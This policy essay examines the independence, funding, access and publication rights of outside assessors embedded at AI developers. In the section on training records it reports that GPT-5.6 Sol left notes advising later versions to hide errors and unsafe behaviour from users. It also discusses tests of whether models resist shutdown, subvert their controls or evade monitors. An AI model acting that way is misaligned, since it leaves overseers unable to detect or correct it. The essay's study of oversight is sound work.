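The experiment supports using third-party assignment, central payment and random re-checks together, but it does not show how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only one of them could not count on the same effect. The whole package might also work less well for AI. An auditor in Gujarat put an instrument in a chimney and compared the reading with a fixed legal limit, whereas AI assessors often have to judge how a model would behave outside the test. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors. With a handful of AI developers and perhaps one or two organisations able to run a specialised test,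 there may be too few assessors to assign at random.

The Gujarat experiment shows that a profession can report falsely on a large scale under one set of incentives, and that the same audit firms can quickly become more honest under another. It does not show that honest AI reports would make models safer. Plants in Gujarat reduced their emissions because the regulator could punish them, and most AI assessors report to nobody with comparable power.

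### When the developer is the client

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath is an early AI example of the trouble a paying client can cause. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released the benchmark's very hard problems in November 2024 but disclosed OpenAI's funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was arranging to hold back. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

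Epoch later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders had only a verbal agreement to assure them that OpenAI, which had access to most of the answers, had not used them. Epoch could have avoided much of the suspicion by naming its client from the start and keeping more of the solutions to itself.

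Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is much larger. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

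In December 2025, Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell AI services to Accenture's clients, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this partnership with an open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar developers from owning or governing their embedded assessors, or having other significant commercial business with them. Accenture appears to fail the last condition.

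Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic could argue that Accenture does not depend on it financially. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. A firm this size can survive losing a client more easily than a nonprofit with 40 employees. But size does not guarantee independence, since Andersen could also have survived losing Enron. It matters more whether the people writing the assessment, or their managers, would suffer if the joint business shrank. Accenture could reduce this risk by basing Faculty's pay and promotions on something other than sales to Anthropic, and by publishing how much it earns from each part of the relationship.

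The Forum's letter also forbids any payment that depends on the findings. A developer could comply by paying the $2 million in the worked example as a flat fee, but the assessor would still fear losing the next contract. The letter addresses this fear separately, by calling for funding arrangements that leave assessors confident that they will still be funded after an unflattering report. It does not specify who should provide the money.

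### Assessors who take no money from developers

METR avoids the problem of contracts by refusing developers' money. It told AFP that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it did not charge OpenAI for investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, according to CNBC (2026). It also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

METR relies on donations instead. CNBC reports that it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* names Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Sijbrandij Foundation among METR's donors, along with organisations linked to effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded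 work on AI risk.

METR refuses fees but still depends on developers for access to models and for the computing it uses in tests. To extend the illustrative example, suppose an unpaid assessor has a 50% chance of losing access after an unfavorable report, and its donors would give $1 million less if it did. Honesty would then cost it an expected $500,000, which is still more than the $250,000 expected penalty for softening the report. Philanthropy therefore works better when donors promise money for several years and do not make it conditional on any one developer's cooperation.

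Critics have also asked where the donors' money comes from. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares held by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund organisations that support METR. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass names, says the shares did not go to it.

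Even if Bass is right about the shares, it is unclear which way they would bias METR. A foundation with Anthropic stock loses money if a damaging report lowers the company's value. But a donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may be more willing to fund an assessor that finds dangers. Neither possibility shows that anyone altered a METR finding. An assessor could answer much of the criticism by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI companies, and donors could help by selling them.

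Public funding avoids the conflicts of interest that come from developers' fees and donors' shares. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need to win a developer's next contract, though it still needs the developer's consent to run a test. But governments can cut budgets and often cannot match private salaries. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to protect the body that licenses assessors from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. A government may also want a particular finding. Public money is therefore safest when a law fixes it for several years and the amount does not depend on the findings.

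For-profit assessors can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors can pay for staff before an assessor has many customers, but they expect it to find customers eventually, and the largest of these may be developers.

### Pooled funds and third-party assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. On their 2025 figures, leading companies spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Anthropic plans to spend an average of $200 million a year on the Accenture partnership, at least four times the largest of these contributions. A developer that can spend this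 much on assessors of its own choosing could easily overshadow a small common fund.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. This would be quick, since no legislature has to act, but a developer unhappy with the results could leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board over six years, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

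Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, with fees that vary with a company's expected workload and the complexity of its systems. An independent auditor would examine the fund's accounts every year. The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto its use. Separate accounts would pay for ordinary evaluations, shared methods and training, public reports, and administration.

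Assessors would compete for work by submitting evaluation plans. A committee with fixed terms would first judge their competence, security and conflicts of interest, then compare prices only among those that passed. If several qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object to an assessor with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not propose a replacement. The fund's administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward assessors for conclusions it liked.

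This would remove the expected $1 million loss in the worked example, as long as the committee didn't favor lenient assessors. If developers captured the committee, they would influence every assessor at once, whereas today each developer has to influence its own assessor. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by giving neither companies nor assessors a role in governing the administrator and by having a public body approve the fund's budget.

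Legislators could start with something simpler than a permanent fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order a "skilled person" to review a firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer. The firm pays in both cases, but it has no say over who does the review when the authority appoints. An AI regulator could use the same power to order a review of a particular model or incident.

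There is a reasonable case for giving developers some choice of overseer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. Developers would opt in to the scheme in return for protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Competition would probably produce cheaper and more inventive methods. But a lenient overseer is also cheaper for developers, and they are the customers, while the public, which benefits most from strictness, does not choose the overseer.

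Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a policy group that promotes independent verification organizations, told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licence that assessors can lose gives them a reason to resist that pressure, but only if someone checks their reports often enough to catch unjustified approvals.

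### Random re-checks

Under the scheme from Kalkar and colleagues, the body that licenses assessors would re-examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences and some that had attracted credible complaints. It could accept the work, require corrections or declare it seriously deficient. An assessor that had drawn unsupported conclusions would pay for the reanalysis, and could lose its licence after repeated failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke accreditation. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be among the organisations inspected by the new body.

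Repeating an AI test is harder than taking a second pollution reading from a chimney. The developer has to keep the exact version of the model, and the assessor has to keep the practice network, the instructions and the logs. Even then, chance affects the results. Suppose the model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, but the assessor falsely reports 7, just below the 20% threshold. If inspectors repeat the test and also get 12, they cannot prove that the assessor lied, because honest runs of the same test can easily differ by that much. They would do better to count the successes in the original logs. Logs can expose an altered result, but they are less useful against an assessor that ran a weak test on purpose. To catch that, inspectors need to compare the test with a plan the assessor filed beforehand, or let another team try harder to make the model succeed.

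ARI's proposal for two private assessors, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, would provide this comparison all the time. If the assessors chosen by developers regularly found fewer problems than those chosen by the government, legislators would have evidence of bias without having to prove that any individual report was dishonest. The proposal would require two assessments instead of one, in a field with too few assessors.

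### Shares, jobs and beliefs

Separating the organisations does not remove their staff's conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should not assess a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. The rule is awkward to apply because many experts have worked at developers and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, they often cannot sell their shares until some time has passed.

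Future employment may be a stronger temptation than shares. For example, a hypothetical evaluator with $1 million of a developer's stock would lose $10,000 if an unfavorable report cut the company's value by 1%. A colleague hoping for a job there that pays an extra $300,000 a year could lose far more by annoying the company. Rules that cover only shares would miss this larger conflict.

The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this question leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He objects that METR could correctly answer "no" to it for an assessment of Anthropic even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He also identifies a METR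 evaluator who worked on a report covering OpenAI soon after leaving the company, and a former OpenAI consultant who later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of an OpenAI model.

Academic journals ask for more. *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Journals mostly require only disclosure, though, so authors with such interests can still publish. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "captured", but his examples show only that the checklist missed some ties, not that anyone softened a finding because of them. Still, asking assessors about the past four years and current job talks would burden them very little.

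Bak-Coleman's other criticisms concern competitors, relatives and donors. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its assessor but does not expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, the standard requires Goodfire only to disclose it. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival that has invested in an assessor might prefer a harsh report on OpenAI, so the conflict could bias findings in either direction. He also complains that the checklist would miss a donor who has invested in the company under assessment, or shares in it held by an evaluator's sister.

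The standard's origins add to his suspicion. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum, so assessors wrote the standard for their own independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links among the Forum's twelve members, including a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. He argues that many of the members belong to a network that effective altruist donors helped to build.

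These links raise the harder question of how an assessor's beliefs affect their findings. An assessor who thinks AI might end civilisation may read an ambiguous result as a warning, while one who thinks such fears are absurd may dismiss it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Disclosure and recusal work reasonably well for shares but badly for beliefs. Nearly everyone qualified to assess frontier AI has an opinion about it, and excluding people for their opinions would let whoever wrote the rule choose the findings.

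Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how best to control ideological conflicts. They would make assessors state their value judgements openly and record how the evidence supports each finding, so that critics could challenge particular steps. They would also forbid paying assessors more for finding more failures, which protects developers from a bias towards alarm. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and to let them publish their disagreements. This seems the most practical approach, provided the assessors actually hold different views and did not all train at the same few companies.

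### Who is left after strict exclusion

A strict rule would exclude anyone who had ever worked for, advised or owned shares in a developer. It would be easy to enforce and easy for the public to understand, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and the rule would exclude its founder, Beth Barnes, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. An assessor without such people could be easier to mislead, and might need months to learn what a former employee already knows, including where a developer's internal tests tend to be weak.

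The number of evaluators a rule excludes depends heavily on how it treats competitors. An assessor might have 40 evaluators, of whom 12 left one of three developers in the past four years, four from each. Barring all 12 would remove 30% of its staff from every assessment, whereas barring them only from assessing their former employer would remove four people, or 10%, from any one assessment. The narrower rule is better for evaluators who have sold their shares in their former employer, because an old job at OpenAI then gives them little financial reason to favor or harm Anthropic. Someone who still owns OpenAI shares could gain from a bad report on Anthropic, and should sell them or sit out both assessments.

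Waiting periods can also make assessors harder to recruit. Brundage and colleagues want one before a developer's employee becomes an auditor and another before an auditor joins a developer. Some engineers will not become assessors if they would have to wait a year or more afterwards before taking a much better-paid job at a developer. Assessment organisations would probably have to pay higher salaries or keep paying people during the waiting period. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods for another reason, to stop embedded assessors from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor, so developers may be more willing to accept them than other conflict-of-interest rules.

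Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period with one company, as is required for auditors of listed British companies. Rotation limits how friendly with the company, or dependent on it, an assessor can become, but it also loses knowledge that took years to acquire. Because so few organisations are qualified, rotating individual team members would be easier than replacing the whole organisation.

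A policy of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which Bak-Coleman cites, offers a compromise that would suit AI. Experts with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, may join the discussion of a medical guideline but may not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI assessor could likewise let a former OpenAI engineer explain the company's systems and suggest attacks, while colleagues without such ties chose the final tests, interpreted the results and signed the report. Current shares, job negotiations and consulting contracts would still disqualify someone entirely, because people can end those ties and the field loses little expertise by requiring it. The EU AI Office has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose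 AI models* reports on.

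## Access inside the developer and the right to publish

An assessor with a secure income and no conflicts of interest still needs access inside the developer. In the practice-network example, an assessor working through an external interface could count 12 successes in 40 attempts, but couldn't tell whether the developer had trained the model on similar networks or whether the developer's own monitoring would have caught a real break-in.

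Training records can answer some of these questions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training, advising later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone testing only the finished model might never see these notes. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites a similar point from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour. He says that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only the developer's internal records can show whether the company trained it to pass.

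Apollo Research therefore argues that outsiders should assess the whole training run, covering intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it plans to sell or supply such assessments, but the GPT-5.6 Sol notes are good evidence for the argument.

An assessor inside a developer can see these records, but the company issues the badge and the laptop, controls which systems the laptop can reach, and can decline to invite the assessor back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research stood by the findings in their report on the Hugging Face attack, but said that they had weighed the risk of deterring developers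 from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They felt this pressure even though METR had taken no fee for the work.

### The inside assessments so far

METR's March 2026 exercise at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR and Redwood then carried out two at OpenAI during the summer. One was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the other was a trial review of how OpenAI monitors its agents, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. For the review, each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on an OpenAI device that never left the premises. The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards,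 but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares the assessments whose size or length is public.

| Assessment | People and time | What they could examine | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents | METR's account of the exercise |
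| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring review, 21 July to 11 August | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation, July and August | Three people, six days over three visits | Records of what the agents did, but not the model involved | A detailed report, from which OpenAI removed nonpublic information |
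| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people, four months | Evidence about four agreed claims | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training | Findings, except those about models OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's six researchers will do about 100 weeks of work in total if they all work full time, compared with METR's three weeks at Anthropic. But that figure is little guide to what they will be able to access or what they can tell anyone afterwards.

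### Systems, documents and staff

Employee-like access means little unless an agreement specifies which kind of employee, because a developer's lawyers, salespeople and training engineers can open different files. Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors the same access as staff who conduct similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended. METR's standard, as quoted in Mother Jones, is the access that an employee studying similar questions would have, including access to the training code.

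An agreement also needs a default for anything it doesn't mention. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that, under Anthropic's October deal with METR, METR's staff get hardware, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's employees should share information with them by default, except in excluded categories. One of these is model architectures, the internal designs of the models, which Anthropic thinks are especially likely to leak. This exclusion could matter for safety because some designs make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

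Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will study whether models subvert the controls on them. Four claims define the work: training did not reward subversion; demanding tests do not elicit it; models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally; and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. To assess these claims, Apollo can examine relevant code and training data, review records of the model's reasoning and rewards during training, and question intermediate versions. OpenAI limits this access to agreed models and periods. If Apollo finds a strange result in a model outside the agreement, it will have to ask for more access, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic could start by asking an engineer sitting nearby.

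Staff can tell an assessor which records to look for, so it matters who chooses the interviewees. OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Employees therefore cannot use this route to raise a concern without management knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

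A better rule would let the assessor choose whom to meet from a full staff list and require the company to give a reason for any objection. This would take up some staff time, and engineers might make careless remarks about unrelated projects. But an assessor who meets only people the company has picked may hear only about problems the company already knows it has.

### Time, and the power to refuse

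METR and Redwood praised the access they ended up with in the Hugging Face investigation, but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend their visit. OpenAI and the investigators first planned a visit of two days. After the investigators noticed gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit. If they had not returned, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

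Charnock and colleagues would make assessments continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Where this isn't yet possible, they prefer regular visits of flexible length to visits that end on a fixed date. They also mention unannounced visits at times the assessor chooses. A developer can prepare for a scheduled visit, for example by making sure that someone has reviewed every recent alarm from its monitoring system, but it is harder to keep that up all year in case an assessor arrives unannounced.

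Even with enough time, an assessor will ask for things the developer doesn't want to hand over. OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to refuse merely because the information is unfavorable. Apollo will struggle to enforce that promise, since it would need to see the information to know why OpenAI withheld it. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that the information companies guard most closely can be what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

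Charnock and colleagues would give assessors anything they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. This would at least create a record of refusals. In a stronger version, someone both sides trust would read the disputed documents and say only whether the developer's reason is genuine. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that could do this, but until one exists, the developer judges its own refusals.

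### Redaction and editorial control

Redaction removes particular information from a report, while editorial control is the power to decide what the report says. Suppose an assessor working inside a developer finds that the developer's monitoring system missed nine of the model's 12 break-ins, and explains the flaw that caused this. The developer could reasonably redact the explanation, since attackers might use it, and readers would still learn how many break-ins the system missed. If the developer could also remove the numbers, readers might learn only that the system had "some limitations". A developer with full editorial control could insist that the report open with the three break-ins the system caught.

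Developers have allowed assessors different amounts of freedom. A Future of Life Institute (2025) questionnaire for AI companies lists several possible arrangements. In the most independent, evaluators publish after a model's release without needing anyone's approval. In others, the company reviews the report first and may redact it, or commits in advance to reprinting an independent report in full alongside its own description of the model. In the least independent, the company reviews the report and publishes it itself.

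Charnock and colleagues want the developer to see a report before publication and to have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The assessor would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The summer's monitoring review at OpenAI fell well short of this. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, gave OpenAI the right to redact it, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers could not tell how much unfavourable information was missing. Both organisations said they expected more openness in future.

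METR and Redwood said that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and that apart from the redactions they removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some of these changes may have improved the report, because a developer can spot mistakes and confusing passages. But many readers will remember a report's tone better than its details, and they can't see where the tone was changed as they can see where text was redacted.

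METR made this kind of influence easier to see by publishing two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anyone can compare the versions and find the sentences that changed. This method works best if the assessor finishes the first version before the developer comments on it, and then explains each important change. It requires almost no extra work, and a developer whose comments only corrected errors should have little reason to object. Comparing the versions can't reveal what an assessor, expecting a complaint, left out of the first one.

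### What Apollo may say about what it could not check

Apollo's November terms are more open than those of the summer's monitoring review. Its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, promises one report on the incentives in training and another on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that outsiders may still find it hard to check how Apollo reached those conclusions.

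Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it (officially confirms it) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the company switched off part of its monitoring for a week during training. If Apollo found the gap in the monitoring logs, it could report it. Without the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not repeat the story, but it could say that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

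The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can be wrong about projects they know only partly, and an assessor shouldn't publish rumors as findings. But asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI what someone said, and if only four people knew about the monitoring gap, the company could probably identify the source. Apollo could protect its sources by asking about several related matters at once, or by checking the logs before it asks.

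The right to report a refusal is the most valuable of Apollo's terms. If an assessor can say what it asked for and did not get, the developer faces consequences for refusing, and readers can tell a clean result from an incomplete one. An assessor without that right may do more harm than good, because its presence makes the developer look open even though readers can't see what the assessor was refused.

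### The October dispute over publication

When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessment in September, he said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried about trade secrets and about evaluators carrying what they learned to rivals. The two people said that the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in its talks with some evaluators.

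Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

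Neither reply fully settles the matter. A right to approve a report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it, and Anthropic would apply it to the evaluators least able to resist it. If Faculty, Accenture's AI business, counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic would both pay it and approve its reports. A right to comment would be enough to correct the mistakes that new evaluators may well make about a complicated system. OpenAI's account of its standard practice doesn't match the summer's monitoring review, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

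Existing contracts may matter more than public statements. Reuters saw one that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses with their suppliers, but an evaluator, unlike a supplier of office software, may need to warn the public about its customer. If a contract defines confidential information broadly enough, the developer gets control over the whole report. An evaluator should therefore insist on a narrow definition, a deadline for the developer's objections and the right to publish if the deadline passes.

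### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October and traces them to a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

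The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives both the company's and the researchers' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its models reason. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

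OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter covered, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It has not published details of the alleged violations, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

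Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Someone doing valuable safety work can still break a secrecy rule, and a company can use a real rule as an excuse to remove a critic. Either way, the dismissals may discourage OpenAI's staff from talking to assessors, because nobody outside the company knows which conversations broke the rule. Wang said she worried that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

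Developers could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic's October instruction does the first by telling staff to share everything outside the excluded categories. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, asks for protection from retaliation. OpenAI's list of approved employees also tells staff who may speak, but it gives everyone else good reason to keep quiet.

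### Whether the November agreements keep Altman's promise

OpenAI's other three agreements are at least as narrow as Apollo's. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR's proposal for such assessments, which outlined a broad survey. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will begin with OpenAI's own tests and hopes to study in 2027 how the results affect decisions to release models.

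Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of bad behaviour and correct them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it creates the same conflict of interest as an auditor's consulting work.

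Critics say none of this amounts to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company could give each assessor different terms and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. The most serious criticism is probably thezvi's, that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could finish any of them without learning whether managers had ignored an internal warning.

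The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues about agreed subjects, and could not read the company's internal messages, would not have ordinary employee access. OpenAI says in its defence that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says the access will help assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

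There is still a good case for accepting the agreements as a pilot. No law required OpenAI to sign them, and the assessors are credible. Apollo will have far more time than METR had at Anthropic, and better rights to disclose gaps than METR and Redwood had in the summer's monitoring review. Refusing them would have left the public with only OpenAI's own account. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group for AI safety laws, criticised the narrow scope of METR's work but considered the collaborations reasonable if they lead to assessments with a better scope and more access. Apollo calls its own agreement an ambitious first step.

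However, a company can keep calling an arrangement a pilot for years. The assessors could guard against this by saying publicly what they expect from the next round, such as a free choice of interviewees, and by declining to renew if they don't get it. OpenAI has already given outsiders two ways to check its progress: the follow-up with Transluce, due in early 2027 with broader access, and the second METR assessment. If OpenAI lets these lapse, the critics will have been right about more than the wording of a promise, but patience will have been justified if both go ahead on wider terms.

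### Assessors who stay for years

If the pilots succeed, assessors may work inside developers permanently, as Charnock and colleagues want. Long stays bring a risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Even without bribery, an assessor who eats lunch with the monitoring team every day learns how overworked they are, and may start to describe a missed alarm as understandable when an outsider would call it a failure.

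Bank supervision offers some evidence on how quickly monitors can be captured. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks. This is one person's impression, but METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, so even short visits may lead to capture.

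Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power and banking among the industries where onsite assessment is already common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Its rules require the operator to give inspectors office space and "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identity, security and safety checks. The operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Federal law also lets national bank examiners question a bank's officers under oath.

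These inspectors depend much less on their hosts than AI assessors do. A nuclear operator can't end an inspector's stay because it dislikes a report, and a bank can't give its examiner a list of approved employees. Legislators who want employee-like access to frontier developers could borrow much of the nuclear rule's wording. Resident inspectors can still miss things. Inspectors were based at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio throughout the years in which acid ate through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Workers discovered the damage in 2002.

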